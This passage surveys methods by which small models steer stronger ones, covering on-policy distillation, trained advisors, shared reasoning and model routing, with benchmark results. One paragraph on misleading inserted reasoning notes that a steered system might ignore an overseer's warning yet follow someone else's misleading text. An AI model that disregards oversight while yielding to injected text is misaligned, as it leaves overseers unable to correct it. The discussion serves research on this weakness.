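*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces W2S-OPD, which trains the strong model on text it has written itself, to match the probabilities that proxy-tuning would give at each position. Yang and colleagues show that this is closely related to Direct-OPD, because proxy-tuning's formula exactly maximises the log-ratio with a KL penalty at any position.

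Yu and colleagues used a pair of models with 4 billion weights to train Qwen3-8B. Its average score on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0% to 51.8%, higher than the tuned small model's 48.8% and the 46.5% that Qwen3-8B reached by imitating that model. Its programming score rose from 57.6% to 60.9%, just short of the small model's 61.5%. They also paired two untuned models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion weights, so that the difference between them represented the effect of size. This pair raised the mathematics score from 17.0% to 23.0%, although both models were weaker than Qwen3-8B.

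Yang and colleagues have a method that takes less compute. They steer the frozen strong model with the small pair, keep the answers that pass an automatic check, and fine-tune the strong model on those. Training one model this way on mathematics, programming and instruction following took 14.8 GPU-hours and gave an average score of 47.1%, compared with 108.4 GPU-hours and 44.7% for a version of Direct-OPD. The same small pair, with 1.7 billion weights, also worked on a student with 14 billion, which scored 41.6% in mathematics, compared with 32.6% when trained on its own unsteered correct answers.

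In on-policy reverse distillation (OPRD), the small pair has less control. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, train the strong model by ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. At each token, these rewards produce a gradient g, the direction in which the model's scores should move. The small pair's change gives another direction, d, which the method scales to length 1. It then strengthens the part of the gradient that lies along d:

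g_new = g + λ(d · g)d

With two tokens, d = (1, 0) and λ = 0.5, a reward gradient of g = (3, 4) becomes (4.5, 4), so the student moves faster in the direction that tuning moved the small model. A reward gradient of g = (−3, 4) becomes (−4.5, 4), so the student moves faster against that direction. If the rewards give no gradient, the small pair has no effect.

This took 11.9% more time and 10.2% more memory than reinforcement learning alone. Park and colleagues compared the methods using small models with 4 billion weights and students with 8 billion. The scores are averages over a mathematics competition and two kinds of puzzle, at five points during training.

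| Model or method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 13.2 |
| Small tuned model | 44.0 |
| Direct-OPD | 37.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.4 |
| Imitating the small tuned model | 45.7 |
| W2S-OPD | 49.2 |
| OPRD | 60.8 |

Averaging over the course of training favours methods that learn quickly. Park and colleagues also ran Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD with the original papers' settings. Both methods are sensitive to how heavily the log-ratio is weighted, so better settings might narrow the gap. More importantly, only OPRD, of the three methods, had correct answers for the student's own work. A firm with thousands of checked returns would probably prefer OPRD, while an overseer who can't check the strong model's work could try training a small model on easier problems and transferring the change. These experiments used competition problems and puzzles with known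 answers, so they don't show whether such a change would help on work that nobody can check.

### When the small model's change does not transfer

All these methods assume that what improved the small model will also improve the strong one. Subtracting the untuned copy helps because it cancels mistakes that both copies make, but it keeps mistakes that tuning introduced. If the firm's old files taught the small model to allow dental costs only when there is a hospital bill, the log-ratio will favour answers that follow that rule, and the strong model will apply the same rule in better-written answers. Unwanted behaviour can transfer in the same way.

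Yang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where training alters only the final layer, a strong model can reproduce the change exactly only if its internal features distinguish the cases that the change treats differently. The strong model doesn't have to represent anything else about the small model, because the parts that the two copies share cancel. The proof doesn't establish whether the change is an improvement.

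The results for Llama 2 suggest that style transfers more easily than skill. A small model can learn to answer politely and refuse hateful requests about as well as a large one, but a large model tuned on arithmetic may learn methods that the small one can't. When Liu and colleagues examined individual tokens, they found many of the largest increases in probability in phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Programming was harder to transfer, and in three of four comparisons the steered larger model did worse than the small code-tuned model on its own. Proxy-tuning can be seen as adding the benefit of larger pre-training to a tuned small model, and Liu and colleagues suspect that general pre-training adds little to a model already specialised in code.

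Style and skill are hard to separate, though, because working through a problem step by step is partly a habit. In arithmetic, proxy-tuning raised the probability of tokens to the left of an equals sign, which set out the calculation, by 0.131 on average. It raised the probability of tokens to the right, which give the result, by only 0.056. Yu and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. Planning made up 8.6% of all tokens but 15.7% of those with the highest log-ratios, while carrying out the steps made up 40.7% of all tokens but only 24.0% of those with the highest log-ratios. The small pair seems to supply a way of working, and the strong model supplies much of the knowledge and calculation. This could explain why Hayase and colleagues' steered model beat the small tuned model on arithmetic and general knowledge but only equalled its 33.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Some of the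 gain in general knowledge probably came from learning how to answer the questions, since the untuned model had scored little better than guessing.

A log-ratio can also be large when both small models give a token a tiny probability. If the tuned model gives it one in a million and the untuned model gives it one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000. Yang and colleagues therefore raise a token's probability only if at least one of the small models gives it more than a minimum probability, though they still let steering lower the probability of any token. Without this rule, their steered model did worse at programming than the small tuned model, but with the rule it did better.

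The same problem grows as an answer gets longer, because the strong model's text drifts away from what the small models would write. Feng and colleagues got a score of 48.8% by training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer, but 45.6% by training on the first 6,000. They also found that a higher average log-ratio didn't reliably mean better answers. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) gives more weight to a token's log-ratio when the earlier and later stages of the small model's training changed it in the same direction. Yang and colleagues measured an average of 42.3% for this method on six mathematics tests, compared with 41.4% for Direct-OPD.

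The small model may also have learned a habit that suited its own training but holds the strong model back. On the Color Cube puzzle, reinforcement learning had made Park and colleagues' small model write much shorter answers. OPRD passed this tendency to the strong model, which improved quickly but then stalled at 52.5%, below the result from ordinary reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues then replaced the untuned copy of the small model with one saved after its answers had already become shorter. This cancelled most of the change in length, and the strong model reached 89.5%.

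## Steering through text: advice, drafts and shared reasoning

Proxy-tuning needs token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. A firm that rents a model from such a service can still change the model's input. The small model can add a hint to the prompt, comment on a first attempt, write a draft or continue the strong model's reasoning, all without changing the strong model's weights. But the strong model may ignore or misinterpret this text, so even correct advice doesn't always help.

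### One prompt for every case, or a hint for each

The simplest way to add text is to put the same prompt in front of every request, and software can search for a good one. *GEPA* (2025) introduced a method in which a language model reads records of earlier attempts, works out what went wrong, proposes changes to the prompt and combines the lessons from the best versions. A fixed prompt suits rules that apply to every client, but it works less well when clients' needs differ, because the strong model then has to find the relevant part of a long prompt.

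In an early alternative, *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to write a separate hint for each request. To summarise a news article, for example, the hint was a list of keywords the summary should mention. They first trained the small model to imitate keywords that software had picked out of reference summaries, then used reinforcement learning to reward hints that led the strong model to write better summaries.

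The hints helped most in customer-service conversations, such as hotel bookings. After training on just 80 conversations, the small model could generate hints about what ChatGPT's next reply should do, such as asking which part of town the customer preferred. The rate at which ChatGPT supplied everything the customer had requested rose from 44.1% to 82.2%, compared with 66.5% after imitation alone.

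On arithmetic problems, the small model wrote a different version of "Let's think step by step" for each question. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 84.0% with these prompts and 81.6% with the best fixed prompt, a difference of six questions out of 250. On a second test, the difference was one question out of 254. Arithmetic problems probably need similar prompts, so writing a new one for each question helped little.

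*Matryoshka Pilot* (2024) extended this approach to tasks with several turns, with a small model guiding a black-box model through each step. It improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 3% to 7%, depending on the type of task.

### Learning from the strong model's results

Asawa and colleagues dropped both the imitation stage and the fixed format for hints. Their advisor can write whatever it likes, and it learns only from the strong model's results. In the two-step form, the advisor writes advice and the strong model answers. Training repeats four steps:

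1. The advisor reads a request and writes several different pieces of advice.
2. The strong model answers the request once with each piece of advice in its prompt.
3. A program or a judge scores the answers.
4. The training procedure changes the advisor's weights to make advice that led to above-average answers more likely, and the rest less likely.

If R is the score of one answer, the advice behind it gets a training signal of

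A = (R − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the advisor writes eight pieces of advice about one tax return and two of them lead to a correct answer. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successful pieces get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, the advisor learns nothing from that return.

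In the three-step form, the strong model drafts an answer, the advisor comments on it, and the strong model revises it. This makes the advisor's job easier because it only has to find faults in an existing answer, but it doubles the number of calls to the strong model when the system is in use.

Asawa and colleagues used the three-step form for the tax returns. An untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy, while a trained one raised it from 64.8% to 76.8%, a gain equivalent to three of the 25 test taxpayers. The same trained advisor raised GPT-5's accuracy from 31.2% to 53.6%. This relative gain of 71% is large partly because GPT-5 started at less than half of GPT-4.1 mini's score, and the researchers have no clear explanation for that low starting score.

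For longer tasks, the advisor writes new advice at intervals. Asawa and colleagues tested this on repairs to a Python library, with new advice after every five steps. A successful repair scored 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40, and an unsuccessful one scored 0. A successful repair therefore scored 0.875 if it took 10 steps and 0.625 if it took 30.

| Advisor for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Problems solved | Average steps |
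|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 19.1 |
| Untrained | 52.6% | 13.7 |
| Trained | 61.2% | 14.4 |

With the advisor, Gemini 3 Pro went from 31.7 steps to 26.3, a 17% reduction. Asawa and colleagues give 24.6% in their abstract, but that figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in training. Simply telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to be efficient made no significant difference.

The researchers also let the strong model decide when to ask for advice, but it rarely asked. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a similarly named commercial product with the roles reversed, in which a cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one when it gets stuck.

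### Finding the advice that mattered

A single score at the end of a long task doesn't show which piece of advice helped. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a strong model that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number. A model reviewing a failed booking might suggest better advice for both the search and the booking, though only the booking advice would have changed the result. Training the advisor on the search advice still changes its weights and can make its useful advice elsewhere less likely.

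They show the effect in a simple model with two possible pieces of advice, one better than the other. Suppose that corrections from preventable failures favour the better advice by 80% to 20%, while corrections from other failures favour neither. An advisor that learns only from these corrections settles at the average of their log-odds. It ends up giving the better advice 67% of the time if half of the corrections come from preventable failures, and 78% of the time if nine in ten do. The problem grows during training because good advice makes preventable failures rarer but doesn't reduce the others.

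AdviSD therefore selects which corrections to learn from. The advisor estimates how likely the strong model's recorded response was with the advice in the prompt and without it:

c = average over tokens of [log P(token | with advice) − log P(token | without advice)]

If c is close to zero, the advice probably had little effect on the response, and the method drops the correction. To decide what counts as close, the researchers measured c for advice written for unrelated tasks and set the cut-off above 95% of those values. For each remaining correction, the method gives the feedback to a copy of the advisor, then trains the original to write advice like the copy's without seeing the feedback. The probabilities come from the advisor, so the method works with a black-box strong model. The advisor can also give no advice.

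The table gives accuracy in percent on BFCL-v3, a test in which models use software tools over several turns. The small advisor has 8 billion weights.

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Small model, untrained | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| Another copy of the strong model | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Small model, trained on final scores | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Small model, trained with AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

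When Agrawal and colleagues instead chose the same number of corrections at random, the scores were 62.9% and 60.6%, so most of AdviSD's advantage over training on final scores came from how it selects corrections. The untrained advisor did less harm here than on the tax returns, perhaps because it had the option of giving no advice.

### Moving an advisor to another strong model

Because advice is plain text, a firm can keep its advisor when it switches to another supplier's model. Asawa and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to train an advisor to match reviewers' preferred lengths. That advisor then raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 0.433 to 0.836. Their software advisor, trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced GPT-5's average from 8.1 steps to 7.1 without reducing the number of problems GPT-5 solved.

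Some of the benefit is specific to the model used in training. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, advisors trained for Gemini and then used with Claude, or the reverse, scored lower than advisors trained for the model they were advising. Without further training, the AdviSD advisors raised the average score on four other benchmarks by 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for BFCL-v3 made results worse on every measure in those benchmarks. A prompt tuned closely to one task can work poorly on another, while an advisor can adapt its advice to the new request.

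### Drafts for the strong model to refine

A small model trained on a specialised subject can also write a full draft for the strong model to correct. In *Synergistic Weak-Strong Collaboration by Aligning Preferences*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version CoWeST. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on correct answers from the subject. The strong model then answered each training question twice, once alone and once with the small model's draft, and an evaluator with access to the correct answer scored both. They then trained the small model to write more drafts like those that improved the score and to avoid drafts like the rest.

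| Task | Strong model alone | Small model after fine-tuning | CoWeST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical questions | 57.4 | 69.7 | 75.9 |
| Medical examinations | 71.8 | 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Classifying unsafe dialogue | 39.0 | 64.3 | 68.3 |

The strong model was GPT-4 in the first two tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo in the third. On all three tasks, the combination beat either model alone, but the fine-tuned small model also beat the strong one, so "weak" here refers to its size rather than its ability at these tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a large general model can improve a specialist's draft, and weaker evidence that a worse solver can guide a better one. That may be enough for the accounting firm, whose small model could be better at applying house rules but still make mistakes in general tax law that the strong model would catch.

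### Taking turns at one chain of reasoning

In Allspark, Liang and colleagues let the weak model write part of the strong model's reasoning. The process has four steps:

1. The strong model writes a short opening passage of reasoning.
2. The weak model reads the problem and the reasoning so far, then writes the next passage.
3. The two models take turns until one of them ends the reasoning or they run out of room.
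4. The strong model writes the final answer.

During training, a frozen copy of the weak model takes the strong model's place. If the final answer is correct, training makes the weak model's own passages more likely. The strong model is used only after training, which avoids running it thousands of times.

In the smaller experiments, a weak model with 1.7 billion weights worked with Qwen3-4B. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's final answers in percent.

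| Weak model | Mathematics | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Untrained | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| Trained to solve problems alone | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Trained with Allspark | 96.1 | 82.8 |

Each test had 128 questions, so Allspark gained two questions in reasoning and lost one in mathematics. The researchers had also used these questions to choose which version of the weak model to keep. The results therefore show little or no benefit over the strong model alone. They suggest that solving problems and helping another model solve them are different skills. Training the weak model to work alone raised its mathematics score from 81.3% to 89.8%, but as a partner it then lowered the strong model's score more than the untrained model did.

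The larger experiments paired a weak model, Inkling-Small, with a stronger one, Inkling, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Inkling's best score was 78.1% alone and 81.6% with the trained weak model. In an earlier test with one attempt at each puzzle, Inkling scored 75.0% alone and 66.7% with an untrained weak model. With a weak model partway through training, it scored 76.0%, solving one more of the 96 puzzles than it had alone.

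Liang and colleagues then paired the same weak model with strong models from other developers. Accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points for Kimi K2.6. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it rose by 17.7 points with a medium amount of reasoning and 5.2 points in full reasoning mode.

These gains are larger but harder to interpret. A strong model working alone had to finish reasoning and begin its answer without help, so it might never answer if it reached the length limit first. In Allspark, the software ended the reasoning at the limit and asked for an answer separately. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this rule rather than from the weak model's text. A comparison with an untrained partner under the same rule would help separate the two effects, but the researchers report one only for Inkling. All the results come from the same 96 development puzzles.

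Allspark saves money in training but not necessarily in use, because each model must read what the other writes. Kimi K2.6 produced its better results with 7.7% fewer tokens, but Liang and colleagues estimate that each attempt cost 21% more. The method also needs a service that lets the customer interrupt the strong model's reasoning, add text and resume. Many customers of closed models can't do this, even though they can add advice to a prompt.

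### What the weak model contributes

When a strong model improves after reading advice, the advice may have supplied facts the model lacked, a user's preferences or a better way of working. The model may instead have improved only because it reasoned about the task a second time.

The clearest example of missing facts is translation from Kalamang, a language with so little written material that most models have learned almost nothing about it. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor on 200 examples and scored translations by how closely their letter sequences matched a reference translation. A human expert scored 51.6 on this measure.

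| Strong model | Alone | With the trained advisor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |

With an untrained advisor, GPT-4o mini scored 33.2, so adding advice had no effect by itself. With the trained advisor, all three models finished within three points of one another, despite very different starting points. We would expect this if the advisor supplied a limited amount of knowledge about Kalamang, most of which GPT-5 already had. The advisor may also have learned to make better use of the translated fragments that came with each sentence, and we can't separate the two effects from these scores. Either way, an advisor that supplies public knowledge will probably become less useful as strong models improve. Advice about the accounting firm's private rules is more likely to stay useful, because a new model can't learn them from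 public data.

Training the strong model directly would still be better where the owner allows it. On the same translation task, Asawa and colleagues raised a 7-billion-weight model's score from 31.2 to 42.4 by training it. Using an advisor less than half its size instead raised the score to 39.0, about 70% of the gain from direct training.

Users' preferences are also private information, and an advisor can learn them from scores. GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 without a list of 100 users' preferred review lengths and 0.63 when Asawa and colleagues gave it the list. With a trained advisor, which had to learn the preferences, it scored 0.85. One user, Matei, wanted ten-word reviews. Before training, the advisor invented a preference for detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words. After training, it recommended eight to ten words and included a finished review as an example, which left the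 strong model little to do. A firm that already knows its clients' preferences might do as well with a program that looks up the right one and adds it to the prompt.

In the software tests, the advisor seems to have learned to give shorter, simpler advice. Before training, its advice on one bug was a long plan that included a guess at the repair. After training, it told the strong model to search the code for a single word and see where it appeared. The untrained advisor had saved slightly more steps, but training taught the advisor to save steps without causing the strong model to fail.

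A model may improve its answer after receiving advice only because it took a second look, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without feedback. On naturally occurring examples, a large model resolved 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it, while a smaller model resolved 26% and 53%, respectively. Because a strong model can fix many mistakes by trying again, an experiment that compares advice only with a first attempt will overstate how much the advice helped.

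The tax experiment did not test how GPT-4.1 mini performed when it revised its answers without advice. When it revised with comments from the untrained advisor, its accuracy was 12.8 points lower than with no revision. Training the advisor then raised accuracy by 24.8 points, but more than half of that gain only reversed the earlier drop. The rest may have come from useful comments, or just from the chance to revise once the advisor had learned to avoid harmful comments.

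Extra thinking clearly explains some gains elsewhere. In the AdviSD experiments, advice from a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no specialised training or private information, raised the score by 5.5 points. That was more than the small advisor gained when trained only on final scores. A firm should therefore test whether the strong model can advise itself before paying to train another model.

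### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

A strong model can fail to use advice even when the advice is almost perfect. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answers to a set of problems, along with full solutions where they existed. Each tested model had up to ten attempts at a problem, and between attempts GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the answer. On the 2024 AIME, the best models still finished 15 to 25 percentage points below the score they would have reached by using all the feedback.

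Most of the remaining mistakes happened because the models failed to use clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, they often chose the same wrong option again after learning it was wrong. The researchers tested several explanations, including overconfidence and familiarity with the subject, but none accounted for the problem. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may use feedback better.

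Detailed feedback helped even when every model had the same number of attempts. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME when it received explanations, compared with about 47% when it learned only that its answer was wrong.

Models can also follow text they should ignore. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted 15 open models on mathematics problems that all of them could reliably solve, and inserted reasoning about a different problem. On average, the models recovered and gave the right answer 74.9% of the time. Mathematical ability was a poor predictor of recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics score but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

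A model that is easily misled may still benefit little from correct guidance. Li and Goyal also gave ten of the models the opening part of a stronger model's correct reasoning on problems that they could almost never solve. None solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten. LIMO-32B recovered from misleading reasoning only 29.3% of the time, and it solved only 8.8% of the hard problems with correct guidance. This matters for oversight because a person or a weaker model might try to steer a system away from a dangerous plan by adding a warning to its reasoning. The system might ignore the warning and still be vulnerable to someone else's misleading text.

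Training an advisor on the strong model's results partly addresses both problems, since advice that the strong model ignores or misuses earns no reward. But it doesn't remove the risk of a confident mistake. In one Allspark example, the task was to write a program that spells out numbers up to 99. Qwen3-4B wrote a correct program on its own. When it shared the reasoning with the trained weak model, the weak model listed the words for the tens in the wrong positions. Qwen3-4B copied the mistake, and its program spelled 99 as "eighty-nine".

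## Routing: choosing which strong model answers

A router chooses which strong model answers and passes the input on unchanged, so the strong model receives no advice that it could ignore or copy a mistake from. In the accounting firm, the router would read a client's papers and decide which of several models should prepare the return.

### How a router decides

For each query, the router predicts every model's chance of answering correctly, subtracts a charge for the model's cost, and picks the model with the highest score. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the score of model m on query q as

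U(q, m) = (1 − λ) · p(q, m) − λ · c(q, m)

Here p is the predicted chance of a correct answer, c is the normalised cost, and λ is the weight on cost, which ranges from 0 (only accuracy counts) to 1 (only cost counts).

Suppose a client has income from abroad and the firm can call three models.

| Model | Predicted chance | Cost | Score with λ = 0.1 | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.535 | 0.275 |
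| Middle | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Expensive | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.710 | −0.050 |

With the low weight on cost, the router narrowly picks the expensive model, and with the high weight it picks the middle one. For a salaried employee's return, the predicted chances might be 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, so the router would pick the cheap model with either weight.

This router decides before any model has answered. In a cascade, the cheap model answers first, a checker decides whether the answer is good enough, and only doubtful cases go to a more expensive model. The checker has more information than the router because it can read an attempt at the problem, but it has the weaknesses of any weak judge, and the firm pays for two answers in every hard case. With the costs above, suppose 30% of returns need the expensive model. A router that identifies them in advance costs an average of 0.7 × 0.05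 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.335 per return. A cascade costs 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.35, plus the checker. When the cheap model costs this little, a cascade is worth trying even if seeing an attempt makes hard cases only slightly easier to spot.

Routing is steering only in a limited sense. The router determines which model's answer the client gets, but each model answers exactly as it would have if the firm had called it directly. A router can't teach a model the firm's house rules, and if every available model gets a return wrong, choosing among them won't help. But routing needs very little access. The firm only has to be able to call the models and know how well they have done before. It can also use the router to enforce preferences unrelated to accuracy. Mills (2026) notes in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* that companies can specify in a router which providers they trust with their data.

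### Predicting which model will succeed

The simplest routers look up similar cases. A nearest-neighbour router uses a small model to turn each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the k most similar old queries and checks how often each model got them right. If the cheap model was right on 12 of the 20 most similar returns, the router predicts a 0.6 chance that it will get the new one right. The firm could build such a router from its old returns without training anything, though it would first have to run every model on all of them and compare the results with the accountants' figures.

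A classifier is a small network trained on the same records to turn the embedding into a probability for each model. It could learn, for example, that foreign income matters more to the choice than the length of the file, whereas a nearest-neighbour router depends on which files the embedding places close together.

Both designs need correct answers. RouteLLM, from 2024, instead learns from people's preferences how to choose between one strong and one weak model. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, as an example of RouteLLM's training data. Preferences can cover questions that have no single right answer, such as how to word a letter to a client. But they record which answer people liked, so a persuasive mistake can count in a model's favour. RouteLLM's measure of success is similar to the PGR. It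 is the share of the gap between the weak and the strong model that the router closes, averaged over different numbers of calls to the strong one.

With only two models, the router can simply predict whether the small model will fail. It scores each query and sends it to the large model if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold sends more queries to the large model, which usually raises both accuracy and cost.

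Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, compared signals that a router might use for this score. The table gives each signal's AUROC, which is the percent chance that the signal correctly ranks a query the small model gets right against one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 50.

| Signal | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
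|---|---|---|
| The small model's own opinion of whether it can answer | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Uncertainty in its token probabilities | 49.0 | 51.3 |
| Disagreement in meaning among several of its answers | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| A network trained on query embeddings | 59.5 | 55.2 |
| A probe of its hidden states | 68.7 | 65.5 |

The probe averages the small model's hidden states over the query at each layer and learns how much weight to give each layer. It uses these states before the small model writes anything. Even this signal misranks about one pair in three. The firm could use it with its own small model, but not with one it rents through an API.

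### A router that learns from whole tasks

In June 2026, the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI released a more elaborate router. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two systems that direct a pool of more powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The faster one, Fugu, picks a single model for each input, while Fugu-Ultra writes workflows that use several.

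Fugu uses a pretrained language model to choose a worker without generating any text. The software runs the model on the input and takes its hidden state at an early position. A small added layer, the selection head, turns this hidden state into one score for each worker. The software uses these scores to select a worker and passes it the input. This takes much less time than having the model write out its choice. Training changes only the selection head and some scaling factors inside the language model.

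In the first stage of training, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on questions with known answers and averaged each worker's scores. It then converted these averages into target probabilities with the temperature formula from distillation.

Suppose three workers are right in 90%, 80% and 30% of their attempts. With a temperature of 0.1, the targets are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. If Fugu were trained only on which worker was best, it would not learn that the second is a close substitute and the third a poor one.

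Single questions don't show how a model behaves during a long job. Some models plan well but are less reliable at editing files or reacting to error messages. Sakana AI therefore added a second stage that uses whole programming tasks, in which Fugu chooses a worker again at every turn and the only score is 1 for a completed task or 0 for a failure. Nobody has to say which choice was right at each turn. The stage uses an evolutionary search, which repeats three steps:

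1. It makes a group of slightly different routers by adding random changes to the current one's trainable numbers.
2. It runs each router on whole tasks, several times over, and averages its scores.
3. It combines the changes in the best routers, giving more weight to the better ones, and uses the result as the new starting point.

The search is practical partly because Fugu has so few numbers to train. The table gives some of Fugu's results in percent. The workers' scores come from their developers where available.

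| Test | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 59.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.2 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 92.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47.2 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 |

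Fugu beat all three workers on seven of the eleven benchmarks in the report. On the command-line tasks, it alternated between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, using Opus at critical points in debugging, so changing models partway through a task may have helped.

On SWE-Bench Pro, however, always calling Opus 4.8 would apparently have scored ten points higher than Fugu. The comparison isn't exact, because Sakana AI ran Fugu in deliberately minimal software, while Opus's score came from its developer, which may have used a more helpful set-up. But Fugu-Ultra reached 73.7% with the minimal software, so a high score was possible with it. The possible difference in set-up also makes Fugu's narrower wins on other tests less certain.

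### How far routers fall short

The usual upper bound for a router is the oracle, a hypothetical router that picks a model that answers correctly whenever the pool has one. Its accuracy is the share of queries that at least one model in the pool gets right.

Researchers often test a new router on their own choice of models and data, which makes its advantage over older ones hard to judge. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routers on the same five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. Nearest neighbours, one of the oldest and simplest methods, came within 0.4 points of the best method on every benchmark. The best configurations still trailed the oracle by 10.6 to 29.4 points.

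The leading routers had almost equal accuracy but made different choices. Some pairs disagreed on as many as 70% of queries, but each router made up for the queries it missed by solving about as many that the other missed. Better training helped only slightly. For one benchmark with nine models, Lu and colleagues increased the training data from 23,000 queries to 302,000, used a larger embedding model, and trained it together with the router. This raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of 1.24 points and left them 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours, given the extra data and the larger embedding model but no training, matched their average.

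Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, had found much the same in January with 33 models and 21 datasets. For their 20 small models, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, list these averages:

| How the model is chosen | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| The best single model every time | 68.0 |
| The best router | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset, known in hindsight | 73.1 |
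| The oracle | 91.6 |

The best router gained about four points over always using the best model, but did slightly worse than a rule that assigned one model to each dataset. Since each dataset covers one kind of task, this suggests that much of what routers learn is to tell mathematics, programming and logic apart.

Routing did better as a way to save money. When Li and colleagues used 13 flagship models with very different prices, the best result matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest single model in the pool, at 31.7% lower cost. The highest accuracy was about 4% above GPT-5's in relative terms. Avengers-Pro, which sorts queries into clusters, was nearly always cheaper than other methods of similar accuracy. But several routers, including the cascade FrugalGPT, did poorly at saving money without losing accuracy, and the commercial router OpenRouter scored 24.7% below GPT-5. OpenRouter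 chose from its own pool of models, which the researchers couldn't change, so the pool may explain part of its low score.

Feng and colleagues report a larger benefit, with learned routers doing 14.6% better in relative terms than the best fixed model in tests that also included images, long conversations and individual users' preferences. The largest of their 18 models was the most expensive but performed only moderately well, and smaller models correctly answered many queries that it got wrong. A router can gain more from such a pool than from one where a single model is best at nearly everything. When the researchers put more weight on cost, simpler routers moved ahead of more elaborate ones.

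Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues found that the oracle's accuracy rose quickly with the first few models and then levelled off, and that the oracle could be more accurate with a small set of the most accurate models than with a larger random set. An accounting firm would probably do better to test three or four good models carefully than to connect its router to hundreds.

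### What the oracle overstates

The oracle is scored with hindsight, by selecting a model whose answer turned out to be correct. Shihab and colleagues argue that some of the 20-point gap to the oracle may be impossible to close for any router that has to choose beforehand.

Let Rₘ be 1 if model m answers a query correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let Z be everything that the router can see before choosing. The two ceilings are:

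oracle's accuracy = average of maxₘ Rₘ

best possible router's accuracy = average of maxₘ P(Rₘ = 1 | Z)

For each query, the oracle picks the model whose answer turns out best, while even the best possible router can only pick the model most likely to answer well. Suppose two models each get half of all foreign-income tax returns right, but never the same ones, and nothing in a client's papers shows which model will succeed. The oracle is right every time, but the best possible router is right only half the time.

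Luck can produce the same effect. If eight models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. The oracle's accuracy would be that high, although no router could be right more than 25% of the time.

Lu and colleagues checked how much of the gap between the oracle and the best router came from this kind of luck. They took ten answers from each model and counted the model as correct only if most of them were. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of the gap remained. This rules out most of the luck that varies between attempts, but not luck that repeats, as when a model that doesn't know the answer always guesses the same option and that option happens to be right.

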